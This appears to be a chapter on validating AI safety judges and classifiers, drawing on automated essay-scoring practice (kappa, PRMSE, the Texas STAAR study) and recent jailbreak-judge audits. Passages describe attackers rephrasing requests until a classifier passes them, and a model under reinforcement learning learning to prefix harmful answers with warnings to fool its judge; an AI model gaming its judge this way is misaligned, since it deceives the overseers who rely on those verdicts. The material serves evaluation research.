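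Most essay-scoring programs, or engines, learn from essays that people have already marked. The engine extracts measurable features, such as grammatical errors, and weights them to predict the human score. For the medical exam, committees of experts wrote the scoring rules, and nobody tuned them to match human scores. A fine-tuned safety classifier resembles the essay engines because it also learns from labeled examples. A prompted judge is closer to the medical exam, since it starts from a written policy.

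### The Williamson criteria

Much current practice follows *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012), which calls for five kinds of evidence. The engine's abilities have to fit the purpose of the test, and its scores have to agree with human scores. The scores should also be related to independent measures of the same skill and stay consistent across tasks and versions of the test. Finally, the program has to examine the consequences for test takers as a whole and for subgroups. In Kane's terms, agreement with human scores supports the scoring inference, results across tasks support generalization, and independent measures support extrapolation. Fit with the test's purpose and consequences for test takers mostly concern the decision.

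Testing programs have paid most attention to agreement, probably because it is the easiest of the five to turn into a number. The usual statistic is quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa for scores with several levels:

κ_w = 1 − Σ(*i* − *j*)²*O*ᵢⱼ / Σ(*i* − *j*)²*E*ᵢⱼ

Here *O*ᵢⱼ is the share of responses that got score *i* from a person and *j* from the engine, and *E*ᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. Because the formula squares the difference, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point one. If the only scores are "harmful" and "harmless", weighted kappa equals ordinary kappa.

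*Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) describes the three thresholds that testing programs commonly take from the framework.

Weighted kappa or the correlation between engine and human scores should be at least 0.70. At a correlation of 0.70, the engine accounts for about half (0.49) of the variation in human scores, which isn't a demanding standard. Whether an engine meets it also depends on the raters, because even an excellent engine can't correlate highly with ratings that are mostly noise.

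The weighted kappa between the engine and a human rater should be less than 0.10 below the kappa between two human raters. This comparison accounts for how hard the material is to score. If two raters reach 0.95, an engine at 0.72 passes the fixed threshold but is a much worse substitute for a second rater. Careless raters weaken the test because their low agreement with each other makes it easy for the engine to pass.

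The standardized mean difference, which is the average engine score minus the average human score, divided by the standard deviation of the scores, should be under 0.15. Programs need this check because an engine that scored every essay one point higher than human raters did would still correlate perfectly with them. But errors in opposite directions cancel, so an engine that scores weak essays too high and strong ones too low could have a difference of zero. Programs therefore repeat the calculation for subgroups.

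Casabianca and colleagues explain the choice of 0.70 but not of 0.10 or 0.15. There are good reasons to limit the loss of agreement and the shift in the average, but the exact limits look like conventions.

### Predicting the true score

All three statistics compare the engine with particular human ratings, which contain errors. Researchers at ETS, which produces the GRE and TOEFL exams, proposed a measure that accounts for those errors, called the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE).

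Suppose a great many trained raters marked the same essay. Their average is what testers call the essay's true score, *T*. If *M* is the engine's score, then

PRMSE = 1 − E[(*M* − *T*)²] / var(*T*)

PRMSE is one minus the ratio of the engine's average squared error to the average squared error from giving every essay the overall average score. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the engine does no better than the overall average.

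Nobody can hire an unlimited number of raters, but two independent ratings on a sample of essays are enough to estimate the noise in a single rating, σ². The engine's error against the true score is then its error against one human rating *H*, minus that noise:

E[(*M* − *T*)²] = E[(*M* − *H*)²] − σ²

The correction can be large. Suppose an engine correlates at 0.70 with a single rater, and its average and spread are the best possible. Its PRMSE is then 0.70² divided by the correlation between two raters. If the raters correlate at 0.60, PRMSE is 0.82, and most of the engine's apparent error is rater error. If they correlate at 0.90, PRMSE is only 0.54. The 0.70 threshold gives the same result in both cases.

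Casabianca and colleagues also mention a real test question on which the usual statistics were acceptable (a weighted kappa of 0.86 and a standardized mean difference of 0.01) but PRMSE was 0.25. A testing program that checked only the usual statistics would have approved the engine for that question.

To find out how high PRMSE needs to be, the researchers took one question from a test of English for schoolchildren, on which the engine had a PRMSE of 0.986. They made the engine's scores worse by adding random noise, shifting the average or changing the spread, and then recalculated the results of 11,532 students. Noise had the largest effect. On a shortened test of 16 questions, the original engine put 98.8% of students at the same performance level as human scoring did. Adding enough noise to lower PRMSE to 0.46 reduced that to 90.0%. On the full test of 32 questions, the figure with the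 same noise was 96.8%, because the question counted for less of the total score.

They suggest a minimum PRMSE of 0.70 unless other evidence supports the scores, and say that values up to about 0.95 call for a closer look at how the program will use the scores. They base this on one question, and their results show that a single cutoff is crude. On the short test, a shifted version of the scores with a PRMSE of 0.66 put 92.2% of students at the right level, while a version with too wide a spread and a similar PRMSE of 0.68 put 98.7% at the right level.

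A filter is the extreme case of a short test, because no other scores can offset a mistaken verdict. PRMSE can't detect an error that all raters share, because its "true" score is the average rating from people trained in the same way.

### Texas, spring 2024

The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* shows how a state applies such criteria. STAAR is the state's school test, and RLA stands for reading language arts. In April 2024, students from third grade into high school wrote about 9.69 million responses to eight essay questions and 16 short-answer questions. The testing companies Cambium Assessment and Pearson scored the responses using both software and people.

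Cambium first trained its engine on data from earlier test administrations, so it could score responses as soon as testing began. During testing, people scored a random tenth of the new responses. A few days after testing ended, Cambium trained a new version on the human scores available by then and used it to rescore all the responses. The retraining was meant to match the engine to how students wrote and raters scored that spring. For each question, Cambium used 70% of the retraining data to train the engine, 15% to combine its two component models, and 15% to check the result.

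Every response that needed a judgment of quality got an engine score, but people decided 28.2% of the final scores. When a person scored a response, that score replaced the engine's, and the raters never saw what the engine had given. Responses went to people for one of these reasons:

- **Chance.** The random tenth let the agency monitor both the engine and the raters.
- **Low confidence.** A separate model estimated how likely the engine was to match the final human score, and people took the bottom tenth. The old and new versions of the engine each produced a bottom tenth, so the total came to about 16%.
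- **Something unusual.** Expert raters took responses full of words that were missing from the training data, and essays on which the two component models were more than a point apart.

Two people read each essay that went to human scoring, and a second person read a quarter of the short answers. Experts settled the larger disagreements on essays and all disagreements on short answers.

The study used the Williamson thresholds and, for short answers, one more that came from PARCC, a group of states that had developed school tests together. Under the PARCC threshold, the engine's rate of exact agreement with people could be at most 5.25 percentage points below the rate between two people. The averages for short answers were:

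| Sample | Same score, two people | Same score, engine and people | Weighted kappa, two people | Weighted kappa, engine and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.8% | 87.1% | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Low confidence | 78.9% | 72.5% | 0.69 | 0.61 |

In the random sample, the engine agreed with the final human score more often than two human raters agreed with each other. This is plausible because the engine predicts the score a typical rater would give and scores consistently, and because experts had already corrected some of the final scores. In the low-confidence sample, the engine did clearly worse than people, which suggests that the confidence model works as intended by picking out responses that the engine scores badly.

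For essays, weighted kappa between the engine and the final human scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.92, well above 0.70. Exact agreement was much lower. On the fourth-grade essay, the engine matched the human score for ideas, on a scale of 0 to 6, only 49.3% of the time and was at least two points off for 10.6% of students, even though weighted kappa was 0.87. Someone who saw only the kappa would probably overestimate the engine's accuracy.

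The agency repeated the analysis for girls, boys, Black, Latino and White students, students from poor families, and English learners. Every question met the thresholds for every group except one tenth-grade reading question, which missed for boys and English learners. On that question, the engine's rate of exact agreement with a human scorer was lower than the rate between two human scorers by 5.5 points for boys and 5.8 points for English learners. For all students together, the gap was 4.6 points, which met the threshold.

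The agency concluded that its scoring was "accurate, reliable, and fair". The agreement figures are good, but no sample in the study was both new to the engine and representative. The random sample includes the responses used to retrain and check the engine, which make up about 29% of its short answers and 17% of its essays. The 15% that Cambium held back was new to the engine, but according to a footnote, the retraining data consisted mainly of responses on which two raters had agreed, and those were presumably easier to score.

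The agreement figures also leave out the about 10% of essays that got an automatic zero, most of them because they had eight words or fewer or because at least 80% of the text matched the reading passage or instructions. Nobody reviewed these zeros individually, so the study doesn't show how often the rules were wrong.

Nearly all the study's evidence concerns agreement with human raters. The study doesn't compare scores with students' grades or other writing, for example. Its evidence of fairness is that the engine matched the raters about equally well for each group. If the raters marked English learners too harshly, an engine that copied them would still pass this fairness check.

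### What agreement leaves out

In a public competition to build essay-scoring engines, one entrant found that the number of commas was "a very strong predictor of score" and used it. The entry came sixth, with a weighted kappa of almost 0.80 (Bennett and Zhang, in Drasgow's *Technology and Testing*, 2016). The engine met the 0.70 criterion, but a student who learned how it worked could have raised their score by adding commas.

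Bennett and Zhang think human ratings need their own validity argument before anyone uses them to check machine scores. Raters can agree for bad reasons. Some stay near the middle of the scale, which keeps them close to other raters, and others may judge by length because it is easy to see. They might also agree about one essay without learning much about the writer. On the GRE, two raters' scores for the same essay typically correlated at 0.74 to 0.79. In an earlier study, human scores for two essays by the same person correlated at only 0.62 for one type of task and 0.51 for the other. Having each person write more essays would help with this, but adding a second rater would do little. A safety test with few prompts has a similar problem, even if people check the judge carefully.

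Accuracy can also mislead the people who build the engine. Madnani and Cahill (2018), in *Automated Scoring*, describe researchers who drop a slow feature because it adds little to agreement with human scores. If that feature was the only one measuring an important part of good writing, the engine becomes less valid even though its accuracy barely changes. A developer that replaces a large judge with a small, fast one takes the same risk.

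Bennett and Bejar (1997) argued in *Validity and Automated Scoring: It's Not Only the Scoring* that testers have to validate the scoring together with the definition of the skill, the tasks, the screen on which people answer and the score report, because they all affect one another. If students struggle with an unfamiliar text editor, their essays get worse, and even a perfect scoring engine will give them low scores that are weak evidence of how well they can write. Safety tests of agents can have the same problem. If a simulated workplace has a broken email tool, an agent can't leak documents by email, and even a perfect judge will report no leak, which is weak evidence of how the agent would behave if the tool worked.

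People also change what they write when they know a machine will score it. In 2001 Powers and colleagues asked experts to write GRE essays that ETS's e-rater engine would score higher or lower than they deserved. Those invited included linguists and software specialists, according to an annotated bibliography from the National Council of Teachers of English. *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays* (Zhang, 2013) reports that one very long essay, which repeated several paragraphs 37 times, got the highest possible score from e-rater and the lowest from human raters. ETS fixed that flaw, and the Texas engine automatically gives a zero to text that is mostly repetition, but such rules only stop tricks that somebody has already thought of. Honest students adapt too, and may fill their essays with rare words and complicated sentences because they think these will raise their scores.

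### The evidence a program should hold

Bennett and colleagues list questions for validating human scores and machine scores, both based on Bennett and Zhang's chapter. The 2014 edition of the American testing standards, as quoted by Madnani and Cahill, also requires programs to document the algorithm's accuracy and the theory behind it, report validity evidence for relevant subgroups, and correct any systematic scoring errors. Zhang set three conditions for machine-only scoring of essays in high-stakes tests: a reasonably transparent engine, broad validity evidence early on, and quality control that catches faulty scores before they are reported. Together, these questions, requirements and conditions form a checklist that can be applied fairly easily to safety judges.

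| What a testing program should be able to show | Counterpart for a safety judge |
|---|---|
| The scoring guide covers the whole skill | The judge's instructions or training labels cover the whole policy |
| The tasks and the software let people display the skill | The test setup lets a model do the harmful thing if it is inclined to |
| Human raters follow the guide and don't use shortcuts | Labelers follow the policy and read the full output |
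| Two people score enough responses independently to measure the noise in human scores | Two people label enough outputs independently, including harmful ones |
| The engine learned from responses like those it will score | The developer built and tuned the judge on outputs like those of the current model |
| The engine's features and weights match the scoring guide | Tests show which properties of an output change the verdict |
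| Engine and human scores agree on a fresh random sample, and their averages match | The same, with sensitivity and specificity |
| People and engine both handle creative, odd and manipulative responses properly | The same for refusals, fiction, code, other languages and attacks |
| Scores on one task predict scores on others | Results on one set of prompts predict results on another |
| Scores relate as expected to outside measures of the skill, and less to other skills | Flag rates relate to incidents in use, and less to length or tone |
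| All of this holds for each important group of test takers | It holds for each model under comparison and for different groups of users |
| The program knows how scoring changes the way people write and teach | The developer knows how the judge changes the models it trains |
| Staff monitor scoring while it runs and can correct errors | The same, with human review of a random sample that includes passed items |

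Bennett and colleagues call for more evidence as a test's consequences grow, even when machine-scored answers are a small part of the test. By that standard, a filter that blocks help with biological weapons needs nearly all the evidence on the list, and an internal dashboard needs much less. The section on safety reports covers how much of this evidence developers publish, and the discussion of controlled edits covers differences between groups of users, including speakers of different dialects.

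### Where the analogy fails

The Williamson thresholds depend on scores being spread over the whole scale, as essay scores are, but harmful outputs are rare. The invented judge in the first section, which caught 80% of harmful outputs, has a kappa of 0.60 and would fail. Its PRMSE, with the human labels as true scores, is −0.01, slightly worse than giving every output the average score. Yet the judge could be quite useful for choosing which outputs people should read. PRMSE also gives equal weight to missing a nerve-agent recipe and wrongly flagging a harmless recipe, though few safety teams would consider those errors equally serious.

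The standardized mean difference, by contrast, is too lenient. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are harmful and the judge labels 2% as harmful. The standardized difference is about 0.08, well under the 0.15 limit, but if models must stay below 1.5% to pass, the judge's error blocks a model that should have passed.

Random samples also provide less information about a judge's sensitivity when harm is rare. Texas had between about 30,000 and 47,000 randomly chosen human scores for each question, and nearly all of them helped measure the engine's accuracy. If one output in 1,000 is harmful, people who label 10,000 random outputs will find about ten harmful ones. Whether the judge misses two or four of those is largely luck, but the difference lowers its measured sensitivity from 80% to 60%.

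Some of the material that safety classifiers judge is adversarial. A few students try to fool a scoring engine, but most are trying to write a decent essay, so Texas can catch many of its engine's mistakes by sending low-confidence responses to people. Someone who keeps rephrasing a forbidden request may well find a version that the classifier passes with high confidence. Sending low-confidence cases to people won't catch that version, and reviewing a random sample will catch it only if the attack is common. Attackers also learn at once whether an attempt worked, while students get one try and wait for the result.

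**A model may have trained against a similar judge.** It took experts to devise the essay of 37 repetitions, but reinforcement learning can find such tricks without anyone intending it, because a model produces huge numbers of responses and training strengthens whatever the judge rewards. If the judge tends to pass harmful answers that open with a warning, the model may learn to open harmful answers that way. Comparing the judge's decisions with people's on an older model's outputs won't reveal that the newer model has learned this.

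Texas dealt with a milder version of this problem by retraining its engine on that spring's responses. A developer can likewise retrain a judge on a new model's outputs, but different versions of the judge will then score the old and new models. The developer would have to run the retrained judge on the old model's outputs too, as Texas did when it rescored every response, and have people check its errors on both sets of outputs.

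## Comparing judges with human labels

Safety researchers usually check a judge against a few hundred human labels, and sometimes fewer than 100, whereas Texas could compare its scoring engine with tens of thousands of human scores for each question. Agreement with human labels is still the most common evidence for the scoring inference. It is also evidence about generalization when people label outputs from new models or new kinds of prompts.

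### Checks on familiar material

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) report a typical check in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, a study of whether models answer harmful questions more readily when they can consult documents. They put 346 harmful questions to five open models under four conditions, including with and without a Wikipedia article that contained the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each of the 6,920 responses was accurate, and two people labeled 100 of the responses. One person agreed with the judge on 96% of these (kappa of 0.92) and the other on 95% (0.90), while the two people agreed with each other on 97% (0.94).

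Those figures are excellent, but this judge compared responses with a reference answer rather than scoring harmfulness. It was instructed to return "true" if a response conveyed the specific names or methods in the reference answer, regardless of any disclaimers. Checking one text for the content of another is much easier than deciding whether an answer breaks a policy.

The study measured harmfulness by the majority vote of three published classifiers, Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard, and it reports no comparison of their verdicts with human labels. The classifiers agreed with each other only moderately, with kappas between 0.47 and 0.66. Their overall flag rates were fairly close, at 14%, 17% and 20%, but on questions about fraud ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of responses while the other two flagged about 15%. This is likely because none of ShieldGemma's four policies (dangerous content,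 harassment, hate speech and sexual content) covers fraud. Indira Saravanan and Fraser also read some of the responses and found accurate answers to harmful questions that the classifiers passed but probably should have flagged. The kappa of 0.90 is not evidence about any of these problems. All three classifiers showed a similar broad pattern across models and conditions, so the study's comparisons between models and conditions are more reliable than the rates of harmfulness it reports.

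The same study used another judge to sort refusals by their reason, and people agreed with it less often, on about 85% of 100 responses (kappas of 0.71 and 0.73). Almost all the disagreements arose when a model apologized for lacking the right documents but then answered the question anyway, and the judge counted the apology as a refusal. Besides measuring agreement, the human labels revealed a specific fault that the researchers could fix.

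Government testers had faced similar problems when the American and British AI Safety Institutes (US AISI and UK AISI) tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. Among other tests, US AISI measured how well the model's safeguards resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. It used harmful requests from HarmBench, a public dataset. Its first judge, a lightly modified version of the published grader StrongREJECT, often gave perfect scores to answers that staff thought weren't very helpful to an attacker.

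The staff therefore graded 50 responses by hand on a scale from 1 (no help) to 5 (very helpful), and repeatedly revised the judge to bring its scores closer to theirs. The final version gave the same score as the staff on 32 of the 50 and was within one point on 47. In 14 of the 18 disagreements the judge gave the higher score, so some of the original fault remained.

One strength of the 50 responses was that they came from the old and new versions of the model under test, under the same attacks. But the staff tuned the judge on the same 50 responses they used to check it, so its result of 32 out of 50 is probably better than it would have achieved on new ones. The staff had also graded "in an ad-hoc fashion", without a written rubric, so a 4 reflected only the grader's own judgment. The institute disclosed both points in an appendix to its report. Readers would need that appendix to interpret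 the main results, where at least half of the responses under each of four attacks scored 4 or more.

### What 100 labels leave unknown

A hundred labels are enough to expose a very bad judge. They say much less about rare harms, even when the results look perfect.

Suppose a judge flags 2,000 of 100,000 outputs. People check 50 of the flagged outputs and 50 of the passed ones, and they agree with the judge on all 100. Finding no harm in 50 passed outputs shows, with 95% confidence, only that at most 5.8% of all passed outputs are harmful (1 − 0.05^(1/50)). If 5.8% of the 98,000 passed outputs were harmful, the judge would have missed about 5,700 harmful outputs and caught 2,000, a sensitivity of 26%. The judge's sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 26% to 100%, even though the check found no errors.

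Each of the 50 passed outputs in the sample represents 1,960 others. If just one of the 50 were harmful, the estimated sensitivity would fall from 100% to about 50%.

Dividing the sample by type of harm makes the error estimates less precise. RAG-Safety-Bench covers 20 types, so 100 labels spread evenly would give five for each. A judge that gets all five right on, say, radiological weapons could still be wrong up to 45% of the time on that subject.

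*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a human check of three judges that check whether agents exceeded their instructions. People reviewed ten cases per judge: four it flagged, three it passed and three borderline ones. The researchers weighted the results to match the full set of cases, and explained that ten cases could reveal a badly miscalibrated judge but were too few to estimate its error rate precisely. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports the same difficulty with a larger check. The researchers aimed to have people review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, because a random sample would contain few violations. They still struggled to collect 100 confirmed violations, and their estimates of sensitivity had wide confidence intervals.

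Reporting an interval helps readers see how uncertain a measure of agreement is. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, compared its main judge with human labels on 185 responses to harmful requests. They agreed on whether a response was unsafe in 178 cases (96%), with a kappa of 0.78 (95% interval 0.59 to 0.91). The published figures imply that only 15 responses were unsafe. The judge caught 14 of them and wrongly flagged six others, so its sensitivity was 93% and its precision was 70%. With only 15 unsafe responses, the true sensitivity could easily be as low as 70%.

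### A Coin Flip for Safety

All these checks used material much like the material the judge went on to score. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), from researchers at the Technical University of Munich, Mila and the Université de Montréal, asks what happens when the material changes. It describes three changes, which it calls shifts:

- Attack shift: jailbreaks can produce garbled or oddly worded outputs, unlike the harmful answers a judge learned from.
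- Model shift: a judge that researchers checked on one model's outputs has to score another model's.
- Data shift: some topics are harder to judge than others. Subtle propaganda, for example, may be harder to recognize than explicit violence.

The researchers randomly sampled 100 requests from HarmBench and sent them to four open models (two from Google's Gemma family, one Llama and one Qwen) with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They used five methods. The simplest sent the unaltered request many times and collected the answers. The others altered or rewrote the request automatically, and some used a judge's scores to choose among attempts or guide the search.

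People then labeled the answers from 1 to 5. A 1 was an explicit refusal and a 2 was an indirect one, such as an answer that changed the subject. A 3 was partial compliance with significant caveats, a 4 was compliance with reservations and a 5 was full compliance. Anything from 3 up counted as harmful. The researchers labeled 2,370 answers, and paid labelers who had passed a ten-example quiz labeled the other 4,272. The researchers reviewed 90 of the paid assignments and agreed with 95% of them on whether the answer was harmful.

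The study compared these labels with the verdicts of four specialized judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. Their average accuracy was between 50% and 60% on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing gives 50%. Changing the threshold for flagging an answer didn't help. On answers from the Llama model, the probability that JailJudge scored a random harmful answer above a random harmless one was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack. Guessing gives 0.5 on this standard measure.

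Combining judges helped little because they tended to make the same mistakes. On answers that the other three judges all got wrong, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%. On some requests, the judges agreed with each other almost unanimously but disagreed with the human labels. A developer who substitutes agreement between judges for human labels could therefore be very confident in wrong classifications.

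The errors also changed which attacks looked effective. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack produced at least one answer that the judge flagged. The more attempts an attack makes, the more likely it is to trigger a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, a set of 1,000 harmless answers has a 63% chance of producing at least one flag. In one of the study's comparisons, the attack that relied most on repeated attempts had the highest success rate before the researchers adjusted for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. More generally, answers did not become consistently more harmful as the attacks progressed, which suggests that some attacks raised their scores without producing more harmful answers.

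Some of the paper's figures conflict. The abstract gives 6,642 labels, but the list of contributions gives 6,442. The first is right, since 2,370 and 4,272 add up to 6,642, and a later audit of judges, *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), also cites it. The paper reverses two percentages, describing 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. It also gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

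The swapped percentages matter most. Nearly four in five answers in the paper's collection were harmless, although the paper calls it "relatively balanced". A version of StrongREJECT had flagged every answer in the collection as harmful, so its precision on this material was only 22%.

### Which outputs people label

To save money, the researchers had people label only the answers that StrongREJECT had flagged. Most jailbreak attempts fail, and some attacks make up to 10,000 attempts, so labeling all the refusals would have used up the budget. But this means the study can't use the human labels to measure how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed.

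It hides missed harm, as any review of flagged outputs alone does.

This sampling also makes the other four judges look worse than they would on everything the attacks produced. The harmless answers in the study had already fooled one judge, and judges tend to be fooled by the same things. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers, 900 are obvious refusals that every judge passes correctly. StrongREJECT flags the other 100, and a second judge is right about 55 of those. The second judge's accuracy is then 55%, close to chance, if only the flagged answers are labeled, and 95.5% if all 1,000 are. The paper contrasts its results with the high agreement in earlier work, but this difference in sampling could explain part of the contrast.

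Both figures are correct. The judge is right 95.5% of the time on a set of mostly easy cases, while the 55% measures how well a second judge assesses responses that another judge has already flagged. Attack success rates count those flags, so the study's evidence that these rates are inflated is stronger than its general claim that judges perform like a coin flip.

On a balanced sample, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, accuracy shows whether a judge can tell them apart, but it isn't the accuracy to expect in use, where the proportion of harmful answers will be different.

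The labels measure something close to willingness, because the labelers assessed whether a model complied, not whether its answer would work. Instructions that would fail could still count as harmful. The American institute instead told its judge to score the content and ignore the model's tone or willingness. A judge built to detect usable help might be right not to flag an eager but worthless answer, but this study would count that as a mistake. Llama Guard also applies its own list of hazards, so some of its "errors" may be differences of policy. A stricter standard would make StrongREJECT's record look worse, though. Only 22% of the answers it flagged counted as harmful when compliance was enough, and presumably fewer contained usable instructions.

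The researchers corrected the success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, which accounts for false alarms but not for misses. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) shows how much misses can matter. Its researchers labeled 100 responses that their judge, GPT-4o-mini, had called unsafe and 100 that it had called safe, with the judge's verdicts and the model's name hidden. The judge matched the human labels on 93% of the responses, the best result of the four judges they tried. Of its 14 errors, 13 were harmful responses that it had called safe. If the researchers had labeled only the flagged responses, they would have found one error in 100.

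Suppose this judge flagged 10% of the responses in a larger set, with the same error rates among flagged and passed responses. Multiplying that 10% by the judge's precision of 99% would give a "corrected" harmful rate of 9.9%. The actual rate would be 21.6%, because 13% of the passed responses would also be harmful. The section on correcting for judge error gives formulas that use both kinds of error.

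Multiplying by precision can also give too low a figure. If an attack produces ten flagged answers to one request, and each flag independently has a 22% chance of being right, there is a 92% chance that at least one answer is harmful. Multiplying by precision would put the chance at 22%. In practice the ten answers would resemble each other, so the right figure is somewhere in between. The study recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first, which is good advice, especially if people then read them.

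The two papers also found errors in opposite directions. StrongREJECT's errors on jailbreak outputs were mostly false alarms, while GPT-4o-mini's errors on ordinary responses were mostly missed harm. A developer can't assume that a judge is generally lenient or strict, and has to choose a sample that can reveal both kinds of error.

| Outputs that people label | What the labels can estimate | What stays uncertain |
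|---|---|---|
| A random sample of everything | Precision, sensitivity and specificity at the true prevalence | Sensitivity, if harm is rare, because the sample contains few harmful outputs |
| Only what the judge flagged | Precision | How much harm the judge missed |
| Set numbers of flagged and passed outputs | Precision and the rate of missed harm; sensitivity after weighting | Sensitivity, if the judge passes most outputs, because each error among them counts for so many |
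| Equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs | Whether the judge can tell them apart | Precision and agreement in actual use |

### New models at the gate

The change of model matters most of the three shifts for a release gate. A developer can keep the same prompts and attacks across releases, but the gate always scores a model that didn't exist when anyone last checked the judge, and the developer wants a new model because it behaves differently.

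*A Coin Flip for Safety* offers some evidence that judges are more accurate on some models than on others. The HarmBench classifier was right about 45% of the Llama model's answers to plain requests and 58% of the larger Gemma model's. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the example was chosen from many possible ones and the balanced sample averaged only 137 answers for each combination of model and attack, which makes the 13-point gap about twice its standard error. The models were also fairly small, and the judges were specialized open classifiers, one of them built on Llama 2, so the results don't show how a frontier model working from a detailed policy would do as a judge. They still give developers a reason not to assume that error rates will carry over from one model to another.

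People may also agree less with each other when rating some models' responses. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated the harmfulness of responses from four models. Their agreement, on a measure where 1 is perfect, was 0.82 for GPT-4o's responses and 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5's. Such measures tend to fall when most responses deserve the same rating, so the gap doesn't prove that Claude's responses were harder to rate. But a developer who finds that a judge agrees less with people on a new model should check whether people also agree less with each other.

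Changing the judge can change the measured difference between two models, even when both judges rate the new one favorably. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training method meant to make models safer. On 252 requests, Llama Guard labelled the original model's response unsafe and the retrained model's response safe. A second judge, based on a DeepSeek model, also labelled the retrained model's response safe in 246 of these cases, but it found a change from unsafe to safe in only 146, mainly because it didn't label many of the original responses unsafe. The improvement seems real, but its measured size depends heavily on the judge, and without human labels nobody can tell which judge was more accurate.

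The direct remedy is to have people label outputs from both models without knowing which model wrote each one, and to calculate the judge's errors separately for each model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* hid the models' names but reported one set of errors for all of them. It argues that its reported improvement is conservative because the standard training method produced more harmful responses, so the judge missed more of them. That is correct if the judge misses the same share of harmful responses from both methods, which a single set of errors can't show.

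Detecting a change in a judge's sensitivity between models takes many human labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% on the old model to 70% on the new one, a developer needs about 290 harmful outputs from each model. If 1% of outputs are harmful, that means labeling about 29,000 random outputs per model. A developer can find harmful outputs faster by using prompts that provoke more harm or by labeling mostly flagged outputs. But harmful answers to provocative prompts may be easier to recognize than those in ordinary use, and labeling mostly flagged outputs can leave out harmful outputs that the judge missed.

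Developers often finish a model shortly before they want to release it, which leaves little time to check the judge against human labels.

### When competent people disagree

The comparisons so far treat the human labels as correct, which is reasonable for some kinds of harm. In the multilingual study, two people agreed on whether the model had given unsafe help in 182 of 183 responses. For other kinds of harm, people disagree so much that the result depends on who does the labeling.

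In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people labeled the same 1,050 pairs of requests and responses. They agreed on 93% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.66, but one labeled 161 pairs (15.3%) harmful and the other 103 (9.8%). The judge labeled 163 pairs harmful and agreed more closely with the first person than the two people did with each other, which makes it a good judge by the usual standard. But if the maximum acceptable harmful rate were 12%, the same outputs would fail under the first person's labels and pass under the second's.

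A judge's measured precision can also depend on who reviews its verdicts. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), three people reviewed 76 responses that a judge had classified as unsafe. One would have overturned five of the verdicts and another 15, so the judge's precision is 93% according to the first reviewer and 80% according to the second.

Some disagreement is labeling error. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) examined cases where most human labelers disagreed with most of a panel of frontier models. It found that people often filed a conversation under one type of harm when the instructions allowed several. For example, they might label a conversation about a financial crime as financial harm but not also as nonviolent crime. Better training and a clearer form would prevent much of this error.

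Other disagreement comes from borderline cases. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, includes responses deliberately written to fall near the boundaries of a policy. Individual people agreed with the benchmark's labels on 72.6% of these responses, and the majority vote of several people agreed on 82.7%. Taking a majority removes some individual mistakes, but it can't settle what the policy means in a case the policy's writers never considered.

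People may also label differently because they know different things. *DisaBench* (2026) asked people with experience of disability to label harms to disabled people. Their average kappa on whether a response was harmful was only 0.31, and they disputed 27% of the cases. Each person tended to give the highest harm ratings to prompts about their own disability, which seems unlikely to be noise. Someone who uses a wheelchair may recognize harmful advice that others miss, and a majority vote would then discard the best-informed label.

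These sources of disagreement need different treatment, but researchers usually hide them all by asking each person for a single label and treating the majority answer as the gold label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas et al., 2025) shows that this can lead researchers to choose the wrong judge.

When raters must choose one label for outputs that could reasonably take either, agreement with their labels can favor the judge that makes more clear mistakes. In an invented example, 20 of 100 outputs are clearly harmful, 60 are clearly harmless and 20 could reasonably go either way. The raters label all the unclear ones harmless. Judge A is right about every clear case and flags the 20 unclear ones as harmful. Judge B passes the unclear ones but also misses ten of the clearly harmful outputs. Judge A agrees with the human labels 80% of the time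 and judge B 90%, so the researcher picks B. If the raters could have ticked both labels for the unclear cases, they would have accepted all of A's verdicts and rejected ten of B's.

Guerdan and colleagues call the set of labels that a rater considers reasonable a response set. They prove that when raters pick a single label, their choices can't show how often they hold each response set unless the form has an option for every set, even if the raters never make a mistake. If the form offers only "harmful" and "harmless", nobody can tell whether a rater who chose "harmless" also considered "harmful" reasonable. Adding "could be either", and telling raters to use it whenever both labels seem reasonable, solves that problem with almost no extra work.

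The researchers tested their approach on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial language models as judges. The judges ranked best by the usual method performed up to 31% worse than those ranked best using response sets.

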